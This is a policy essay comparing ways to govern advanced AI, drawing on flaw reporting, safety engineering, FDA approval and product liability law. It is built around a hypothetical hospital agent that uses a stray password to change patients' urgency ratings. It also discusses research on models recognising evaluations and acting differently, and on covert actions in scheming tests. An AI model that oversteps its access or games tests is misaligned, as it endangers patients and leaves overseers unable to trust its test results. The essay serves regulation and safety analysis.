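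NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most model behaviour should stay out of the CVE list because CVE numbers are for discrete flaws that someone can fix. In NVIDIA's view, a model that gives a harmful answer to a hostile prompt is still turning inputs into outputs as its training determined. Other models have the same kind of weakness, so customers learn nothing useful from a number for one of them. NVIDIA compares a model to a database behind a website, where the website is at fault if it passes an attacker's commands to the database. NVIDIA allows one likely exception, for models in which an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour by poisoning the training data, because those weights are a specific thing to track.

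According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the CVE programme's working group on AI emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

NVIDIA is right that a number has little value if it doesn't lead to a fix. But its argument leaves almost no room for misalignment. An agent that logs in with someone else's password is also doing what its training determined, so NVIDIA's test does not count this as a flaw in the model, even though the developer did not intend it. One weakness of the database comparison is that a website can check commands written in a formal language, but no application can reliably recognise every harmful request in English.

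### No patch and no final test

A developer that accepted the hospital's report would find no faulty line of code to correct, because the behaviour comes from the model's weights as a whole. The developer could train the model further, add a filter or change the agent's instructions. Any of these might make the behaviour rarer without removing it, and further training might also change other behaviour.

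It would also be hard to tell whether the fix had worked. Longpre and colleagues point out that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that customers often cannot see which version of an online service they are using. Suppose the agent misused passwords in three of 100 trial runs before the fix and in none of 100 afterwards. The true rate after the fix could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level, so the trial would not show that the fix had changed anything. More runs would give a more precise estimate, but only for the situations tested. The results could also be distorted if the agent recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently.

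The same flaw may exist in many models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same vulnerabilities. Flaws also spread when people build on one another's models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models and found 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 software repositories. Ordinary programs share faulty components too, but their developers can usually replace a component with a corrected version. Because one flaw can affect many models, there is also an argument for numbering each flaw instead of each model.

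In a 2021 presentation, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, the Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT centre, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed a separate process for these flaws. In 2025, Longpre and co-authors argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that outsiders need a proper way to report flaws in general-purpose AI, whether or not the flaws concern security.

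FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built next, uses that broader definition. Its form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, so the hospital could report its agent without naming an attacker. The form also asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material and directs those reporters to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The system can send one report to many developers, agencies and databases. Kapoor and Narayanan co-authored FLARE-AI, and it fits their view that AI needs better versions of ordinary institutions.

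By June 2026, FLARE-AI had an online demonstration, and several organisations had committed to connect to it. The CERT centre will review the reports it receives and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But the scheme is voluntary, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates to future research. They consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting. The small size of the public AI Vulnerability Database supports their view. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 entries, all from 2022 and 2023.

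Security incident reporting would be easier for the hospital because it covers events that have already happened, and the access log is enough to prove the breach. An agency could then warn other hospitals, but it could not tell from this report how often the same model misuses passwords elsewhere. For that, it would need the developer's test results or reports from many customers.

### When the product is the adversary

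Lai and Spring define secure by design as reasonable protection against "malicious cyber actors". Security teams usually think of adversaries as outside attackers or disloyal insiders. The hospital agent fits neither description well, since nobody directed it to do harm and it had no grudge against its employer.

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes people who hack AI systems and people who use AI to hack from AI systems that hack on their own, without malice. He thinks the last may be the most destabilising. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. A person asked to design an engine that passes the test would know that this was cheating, but an AI system might arrive at the same trick simply because nobody had ruled it out. People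 rarely spell out every limit when they ask for something, because they expect others to understand the context.

Many security professionals would compare such an agent to an insider, and the comparison is apt in many ways. Insiders have legitimate access, so defences at the organisation's boundary do little to stop them. Organisations therefore avoid trusting any one employee completely and check what employees do. These precautions work even when nobody knows why a person broke the rules, which is useful for AI because experts disagree about what motives an agent has, if any. The comparison also assigns the problem to security teams that already have a budget for it.

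Organisations control their staff largely through deterrence. Employees usually know when they are breaking the rules, and they can lose their jobs or go to prison for it. An AI agent may not know when it is breaking the rules, and such penalties may not deter it. Employers also rely on references and years of observed behaviour, whereas a developer may replace a model every few months with a new version that has no track record. Tests can partly fill the gap, but they are less informative than a reference from a former employer because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

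The comparison also understates the scale of the problem. A disloyal employee usually works for one organisation, while copies of a flawed model can work for thousands at once. If a hospital uses one copy to check another's work, both may have the same flaw. Unlike an employer, however, a developer can rerun an incident, examine the model's internals and retrain every copy it controls.

For current agents, the insider comparison is a good guide to permissions and monitoring. It would become less useful if models grew much more capable than the people and tools that monitor them, as "AI 2027" predicts. The comparison also helps the hospital more than the developer, because the hospital can restrict an agent it doesn't trust, while the developer has to decide whether to sell that agent to everyone.

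### The record of software security

Anyone who wants software security to take on AI risks should also consider how well it has handled software. Coordinated disclosure has been a success. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that outside reports improved security in various industries and led companies to release patches much sooner. The US requires its civilian agencies to have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt disclosure processes.

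Prevention has gone less well. Buyers can't easily judge whether a product is secure, so companies often gain more from releasing it early than from fixing its flaws. Standard software licences disclaim most liability for the consequences. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, criticised products that ship with vulnerabilities and leave consumers to fix them, according to Digital Watch's *US official warns of rising AI cyber-threats, calls for secure design*. CISA's secure by design campaign is meant to change this, but its guidance is voluntary for manufacturers.

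AI developers face similar incentives. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2024 that existing law left it unclear whether a developer would be liable if someone used its AI system to damage critical infrastructure. Users take risks as well. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found that programmers frequently use models without checking where they came from, and that some switch off their tools' safeguards. If companies and their customers neglect flaws that have known fixes, they are unlikely to work on flaws without known fixes unless they are required to.

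AI is also adding to the work by finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Infosecurity Magazine reports forecasts of between 50,000 and about 70,000 new CVE records in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reports that GitHub, which hosts software projects, had issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August. Participants at a CVE Program forum in July said the workload was difficult to sustain and that duplicate and false reports made it worse (CVE Program, 2026). Volunteers who maintain free software have the fewest resources to deal with it.

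Some speakers at the forum considered the alarm excessive, since attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. AI can also help with repairs. A speaker from the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes from a human reviewer. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that defenders will benefit from the same tools as attackers, at least in organisations that can afford the tools and install updates quickly, though a small hospital may be unable to do either.

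*Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that the CVE programme has also designed for leading AI companies. The companies would assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other organisations' products, after a human has validated each flaw. If the supplier has no numbering authority of its own, the AI company could publish a record 72 hours after contacting the supplier, provided nobody else had published one. The trial would give AI developers a formal role in reporting flaws in other organisations' products, but it would not require them to report how their own models misbehave.

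## Advanced AI in the terms of safety engineering and medicine

Security teams plan for an adversary, but the hospital's agent put patients at risk without one. Safety engineers and medical regulators are more used to harm that nobody intended. Aircraft crash and drugs injure people even when everyone involved wanted them to work, so these engineers and regulators don't have to prove bad intent before they act.

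### Hazards and broken parts

Safety engineers call a system state a hazard if it can lead to an accident, as when two aircraft fly too close together. Hazard analysis means finding such states before anyone gets hurt. In one traditional method, failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through a design part by part, list the ways each part can break and trace the consequences. This method suits pumps and valves, but engineers using it would find little wrong at the hospital, where the password worked, the database stored what the agent entered and the bookings fit the week.

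Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed her version of system safety for accidents that come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. She argues that many accidents happen this way, and she counts managers, procedures and regulators as parts of the system, along with machines. On this view, safety depends on whether all the parts together keep the system out of hazardous states.

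Her method, STPA, starts from the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. Analysts then map who controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it at the wrong moment, or stop too soon. Finally, they look for reasons each of these might happen.

At the hospital, the loss is an injured patient and the hazard is an urgent case waiting behind routine ones. Changing an urgency rating is a control action, so an analyst would ask what happens if the wrong person or program does it. She would find that nobody tells the doctors when a rating changes. She could have recommended an automatic alert without predicting that an agent would find a password or why it would use it. The alert could have exposed the problem on the first day instead of the tenth.

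*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that used both methods to find hazards in machine-learning systems. The research also found that the methods remain workable only with continuous monitoring after deployment.

### Dobbe's criticism of AI safety

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology uses Leveson's work to criticise AI safety research. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, published a week earlier. Dobbe objects that the report defines safety mainly by what a model outputs, and then concentrates on technical ways to improve those outputs. He thinks this confuses safety with reliability.

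A component can be reliable on its own, but safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and surroundings. Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition system can work perfectly for someone who uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts in aviation are often wrong, yet flying is safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

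General-purpose models also have the problem Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software lacks the physical limits that steel places on a bridge designer, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the software should or shouldn't do. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that many safety-critical organisations should use simpler models or none.

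Critics of translation usually complain that existing fields are too narrow for AI risks. Dobbe makes the opposite complaint, that the vocabulary of AI safety is too narrow and an older field has a better one. The hospital case supports him, since a model could be completely reliable at filling the schedule and still endanger patients. (Whether all of AI safety belongs inside an engineering discipline is a different matter, and the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny it.)

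But Dobbe goes too far when he says that nobody can make a safety claim without a context of use. A model's tendency to use stray passwords goes with it to every customer, so even if hospitals added alerts, banks would still have the problem. A model's ability to break into computers also exists before anyone has chosen a context.

Dobbe could answer that a laboratory is also a context. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face involved a test environment, its network connections and the people watching it, and an analyst could have mapped all of these. This gives system safety an advantage over rules that apply only once a product goes on sale. The harder problem is that STPA depends on listing the available control actions, and an agent that can write and run its own programs can take actions that nobody listed.

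### The safety case

In nuclear power and some other industries, an operator has to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, calculations or records. The burden of proof falls on the operator, and the regulator doesn't have to prescribe every test in advance, which helps when a technology is new.

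Several researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to AI. In "Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that the model is incapable of causing the catastrophe in question, that safeguards are strong enough to stop the model if it tried, that the model is trustworthy even though it has the ability, or that other AI systems that have earned trust judge it safe.

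The argument from incapability is the easiest to check, but it is steadily becoming unavailable as models grow more capable. A developer can't argue that its models are incapable of hacking once they have broken into another company. The argument from safeguards is close to ordinary security, and the hospital could make a version of it by removing the stray password and showing that the agent has no other way to reach the ratings. The other two arguments depend heavily on what tests reveal about a model's behaviour, which is much harder to establish.

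Kierans and colleagues point to DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, so an engineer can trace a piece of code back to the requirement it serves. Nobody can do that for the billions of numbers in a frontier model, because no one wrote them to meet a requirement.

A safety case also has an obvious weakness, since the company seeking permission writes the argument. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry let serious problems persist despite formal compliance. An AI safety case would need a well-informed reader with the authority to reject it.

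### How medicine approves a product

Medical regulators rely more on trials than on arguments about design. A drug's maker states which condition the drug treats, in which patients and at what dose. The first trials usually involve a few dozen people and are used to find a safe dose. Later trials test whether the drug works in a few hundred patients, and then compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. Each stage limits how many people are exposed to an unknown danger. If the regulator approves the drug, the maker still has to report side effects, because some are too rare to appear in any trial.

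Medical devices, including software, follow a similar route, with less testing for lower-risk products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes. Intended use is central here as well, because the same program might need no review as a fitness tool but extensive review as a test for heart disease.

Software changes more often than a pill, so the FDA lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised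 them. The FDA therefore began adapting its existing process to AI before there was a new law.

The plans work when the maker knows what will change, as when a company retrains its X-ray software on new images and can say in advance how accurate the new version must be. But a company that builds on someone else's frontier model may learn of a change only when it arrives, and the update may affect abilities the company never thought to test.

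### The FDA's position on generative AI

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency had given a few generative tools, including two that draft radiology reports, a designation that speeds up review, and had admitted others to a pilot in which companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation.

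In August, the agency asked for advice. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, and the agency stresses that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The comment period ended on 19 October, after patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds of responses, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

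The FDA has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it acknowledges that for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It is therefore considering an assessment of competence, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by having clinicians judge the device's answers or by running it in the background on real cases.

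The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm an error could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists levels of independence that range from giving information, to recommending an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. This is a sensible way to rank risks, and it would put an agent that changes urgency ratings unsupervised near the top. But Covington points out that the agency hasn't said how much testing each combination of independence and potential harm would require.

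The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. One good reason to do so is that, in the agency's view, static tests aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world environments (Medical Device Network, 2025). Lenz observes, however, that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

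The FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than the frontier model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information in a "master file", which device makers could then cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe. Dobbe would approve of judging the whole device. The drawback is that fifty device makers might test the same model for fifty purposes without anyone being responsible for what it does outside those purposes.

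### Approving frontier models like drugs

Some people want a regulator to approve the models themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in an October 2026 interview (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). According to a Chinese report on the interview, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton wants companies to convince a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. He estimates that doing this for a drug costs about a billion dollars, and thinks AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

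TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* compares related proposals from the heads of two leading laboratories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body funded by the industry and backed by the government to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, biology and deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models.

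Both plans would test whether a model can do certain dangerous things, whatever its maker sells it for, so no one would have to declare a medical-style intended use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) extends this idea with a published scale of AI hazards, based on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Each level would have its own safeguards, and the scale would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. For severe risks, this is a better approach than drug approval because safeguards can be set without knowing the intended use, just as a laboratory can decide how securely to store a virus without knowing what a scientist intends to do with it.

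Cost is a common objection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The concern applies at least as much to general-purpose models, which have more uses that such rules could delay. A billion-dollar process would also favour the companies that already dominate the market. Hassabis would limit this by exempting start-ups and academic systems.

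A bigger difficulty is that drug trials take years, while developers replace their best models within months. Thirty days is long enough to test whether a model can write a working attack, but not to learn how it behaves over a year in a hospital. A slow review would also create safety risks, because defenders would wait longer for tools that find flaws in their software.

A review can also cause delay because nobody knows how to pass it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop providing two models to foreigners without a licence, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argues that the government had in effect created a licensing system whose requirements even its officials didn't know. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release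 is reasonable but wants published thresholds and deadlines. She notes that encryption export rules long included public limits while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

The remaining worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) compares AI unfavourably with medicine, where drug companies must run trials under a framework the FDA sets. She says that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. In her view, a review designed with those companies would not be independent.

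Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, replies that capture is worse without an agency. The June shutdown came after Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and its chief executive told the Treasury secretary. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding. Rasser is right that the process isn't neutral without an agency. But a new agency would still have to hire from the small group of experts Hatheway describes, and legal independence would not by itself give it the knowledge to challenge a developer.

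Like drug approval, most of these plans also concentrate on release and leave a gap before it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is an exception, since it would put independent examiners inside the companies. Kierans and colleagues argue that a frontier model can be dangerous during training or while its developer uses it internally. Unlike a drug in a company's freezer, an AI agent can act while it is still in a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July.

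### A product with no fixed use

The medical system depends on a treatment's intended use to determine which patients belong in the trial, what counts as success, which side effects are tolerable and which claims the label may include. Hair loss can be a tolerable side effect of a cancer drug, but not of a headache pill.

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no fixed condition to treat, no defined group of patients and no dose. One customer uses it to book scans, another to write software and a third to talk through a bereavement. Its developer can't say what error rate is acceptable, because a mistake that hardly matters in a poem could kill someone in a prescription. Kierans and colleagues distinguish AI that is risky because of what people use it for from models that are risky because of what they can do, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for each.

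Even a product with a declared medical purpose can end up doing something else. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's explanation that the intended use of generative AI devices is harder to confine because they may accept open-ended requests, carry out several subtasks and change when someone alters the model or its instructions. A conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions to a patient. According to Lenz, the FDA leaves a related gap by not discussing how makers should write the design requirements that would set the standard for passing a test.

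Companies can also choose a use that avoids review. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in healthcare are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. The hospital's agent is such a tool. Booking might need no approval, and a review based on that use would probably have missed the changes to urgency ratings.

Medicine tolerates some departures from intended use. Doctors legally prescribe many drugs for conditions that the regulator never reviewed, often with good results. But a doctor knowingly makes each of those decisions and can answer for it, whereas nobody at the hospital decided to let a booking agent set clinical priorities.

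### What a clean trial can show

Suppose the developer fixes the agent and runs it 10,000 times without a single improper change to a patient's record. The earlier calculation for 100 clean runs generalizes. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

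After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers use the agent a million times a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the trial can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million clean runs.

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If 10,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction, the bound is again 3 in 10,000. If 100,000 people then take the drug in its first year, that means at most about 30 reactions spread over the year, and doctors may notice a pattern after the first few. Software can reach a million uses on its first day, which leaves less time to notice a pattern.

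The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand variations on one referral letter give much less information than ten thousand different letters. The lack of an intended use matters most here, because a statistician who can draw a fair sample of patients with high blood pressure can't do the same for everything people might ask a frontier model to do next year.

### When the model recognises the test

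The calculation so far assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the trial as in the hospital. If it instead recognises 90% of the trial runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 runs show how it acts when it takes the situation to be real. The upper bound then rises to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures a day if the agent never mistakes real use for a test. In general, if the agent recognises a share *r* of the *n* tests, the bound is 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If it recognises all of them, a clean record sets no limit on failures in use, however many runs there are.

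In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Needham and colleagues tried to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human comparison. Both people and models spotted tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

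That result doesn't give a value for *r*, because Needham and colleagues asked the models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may not behave differently if it does. "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025), by OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research, provides some evidence on whether behaviour changes. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task, and tested them in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, so it may account for some of the improvement.

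These figures come from 2025 models, which have since been replaced by stronger ones. Later evidence from Apollo's inconclusive tests of Claude 4.6 is less precise but more worrying. Written reasoning may also understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing so.

Medicine has a way to deal with people responding to being in a trial, but it doesn't transfer well to AI. People in clinical trials often take their pills more regularly than other patients, and many feel better simply because someone is treating them. Researchers therefore give a comparison group a placebo and hide who receives which. Both groups respond to being in a trial, so the difference between them still shows what the drug does. This works because the patients' awareness of the trial doesn't change the drug itself. In an AI trial, the product being tested may detect the test and behave differently.

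Car emissions are a closer comparison. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and European regulators later made road tests part of approval. The equivalent for AI is to observe the model doing real work. The FDA's idea of running a device in the background on real cases does this. It should work well for software that only gives advice, because real cases contain few clues that the software is being tested.

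An agent is harder to test in this way because it takes actions. If the hospital lets it change real records, the test itself can harm patients, but if the hospital blocks or fakes the changes, the agent may detect this. Volkswagen's cars polluted on almost every journey, so a few drives were enough to catch them. An agent that misuses a password once in 10,000 bookings would probably pass a similar road test, and only monitoring across many hospitals would reveal the pattern. Relying on monitoring is acceptable if each failure is a delayed scan that staff can correct, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic, because the first evidence from real use might be the accident itself.

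## Advanced AI in the terms of consumer protection and product liability

Courts and consumer protection agencies judge what a company sold, what it told its customers and whom it hurt, and they don't have to approve a product before people use it. They can therefore deal with a general-purpose model without first deciding how to test everything it might do. Most of the US law they would use is decades old and can be applied to AI without a new statute.

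### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone.

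Congress added a three-part test for unfairness to the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist is a fairly easy case of deception. If a chatbot talks to a child about suicide for weeks without alerting anyone, that could be unfair even if the company promised nothing, because the child can't reasonably avoid the harm. The company would point to the users who find the chatbot helpful, but the practice at issue would be omitting the safeguard, which has fewer benefits than offering the chatbot.

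A deception claim over the hospital's scheduling agent would depend on how the agent was marketed. If the maker made no false claim about the agent's permissions, the FTC would probably argue unfairness instead. The patients didn't know the agent existed, so they couldn't avoid it, and a delayed scan can be a substantial injury.

Deception means something different in AI safety, where the worry is often that a model will deceive its own developer, which alone would not violate the FTC Act. But the FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims in their advertising. If a developer advertises a model as safe because it passed tests, but the model probably recognised that it was being tested (test awareness), the FTC could ask whether the results were a reasonable basis for the claim.

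### No exemption for AI

Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued in September 2026 that the authorities should already be using these powers. According to ANI, she wrote on X that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". In her view, selling flawed AI tools without adequate measures to stop "rogue or defective AI agents" can be unfair or deceptive. Her argument covers both kinds of agent, so the FTC would not have to establish what an agent was trying to do. Khan also wants new rules for AI, modelled partly on those for banks and utilities, alongside enforcement of existing laws.

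Khan is right that the law gives AI companies no general exemption, but the current commissioners decide which cases to bring. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It first obtains an order telling the company to change its conduct, and the company faces fines if it disobeys.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws and have been more active. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes a letter in which 42 of them demanded that AI companies reduce "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so state officials were already using a term from AI safety.

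On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states say that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* adds that the complaints cite cybersecurity incidents involving AI as evidence of poor risk management. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

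The states also want a court to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). So a consumer protection case brought by eight attorneys general now includes the kind of concern that critics say translation drops. But the request fits awkwardly there, because judges normally tailor an order to the violation they have found, and a misleading claim about teenagers' safety has little to do with how OpenAI trains its next model. A judge would also need a way to tell whether a model is aligned, and researchers don't yet have one. The states are more likely to get such a term in a settlement, because a company can agree to conditions that no court would impose.

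### Negligence, defects and warnings

Injured people can also sue for themselves. An editorial carried by DT Next argues that lawsuits are the best remedy available now because liability law already exists, it affects companies' profits, and comprehensive federal regulation is unlikely soon. The editorial concedes that courts move slowly, but says that judges can work out how old law applies to AI only if people bring them cases.

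In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused her injury. A design defect claim concerns the product instead of the company's conduct. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and often require the plaintiff to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. In a failure-to-warn case, she must show that the company should have warned people about a danger and that a warning would have prevented the injury.

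It's easy to describe a safer chatbot, such as one that checks users' ages or ends a conversation about self-harm and directs the user to a crisis line. The maker of the hospital's agent could have required a person to approve any new login, and an engineer can demonstrate to a jury that such a check works. But if the complaint is about the model's tendency to misuse passwords, the alternative design is different training. The plaintiff would have to show that this training would have made the failure rarer without causing others, and only the developer may be able to run enough tests to find out. Lawyers therefore have good reason to focus on the agent's permissions rather than the model's behaviour.

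A warning would probably do little for the patients, since the maker would give it to the hospital. Some developers publish long reports on how their models misbehave in tests. A court might treat such a report as a warning, or as proof that the developer knew of the danger and sold the model anyway. A company that fears its report will be used as proof has a reason to test less, although negligence law partly corrects for this because a company can also be liable for dangers it should have known about.

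### What the chatbot cases have decided

The best-known US ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violation of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices.

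The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was not a product and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

On the first argument, the judge separated the app from the ideas expressed in it. US courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. But Garcia also complained about design choices, including the lack of age checks and the human mannerisms that the company gave its characters. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about such defects. On the second argument, she said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the defendants had not explained what made it expressive.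 *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis of this question cursory.

The judge also found that the defendants had a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. The judge allowed the deception claim to proceed because Garcia alleged that the characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed them, but rejected a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

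The ruling on Google may matter most for frontier models. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google and that Google supplied essential computing services. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. The judge let the claim against Google proceed. If a small company had built the hospital's agent on someone else's frontier model, a patient could try the same argument against the model's developer, though it would be weaker if the developer had only sold access to the model on standard terms.

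The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case, and Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that they settled four other cases too. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had suggested that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope. But by the time of the settlement, Character.AI had added parental controls and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The lawsuits probably contributed to those changes, though bad publicity and political pressure also encouraged them.

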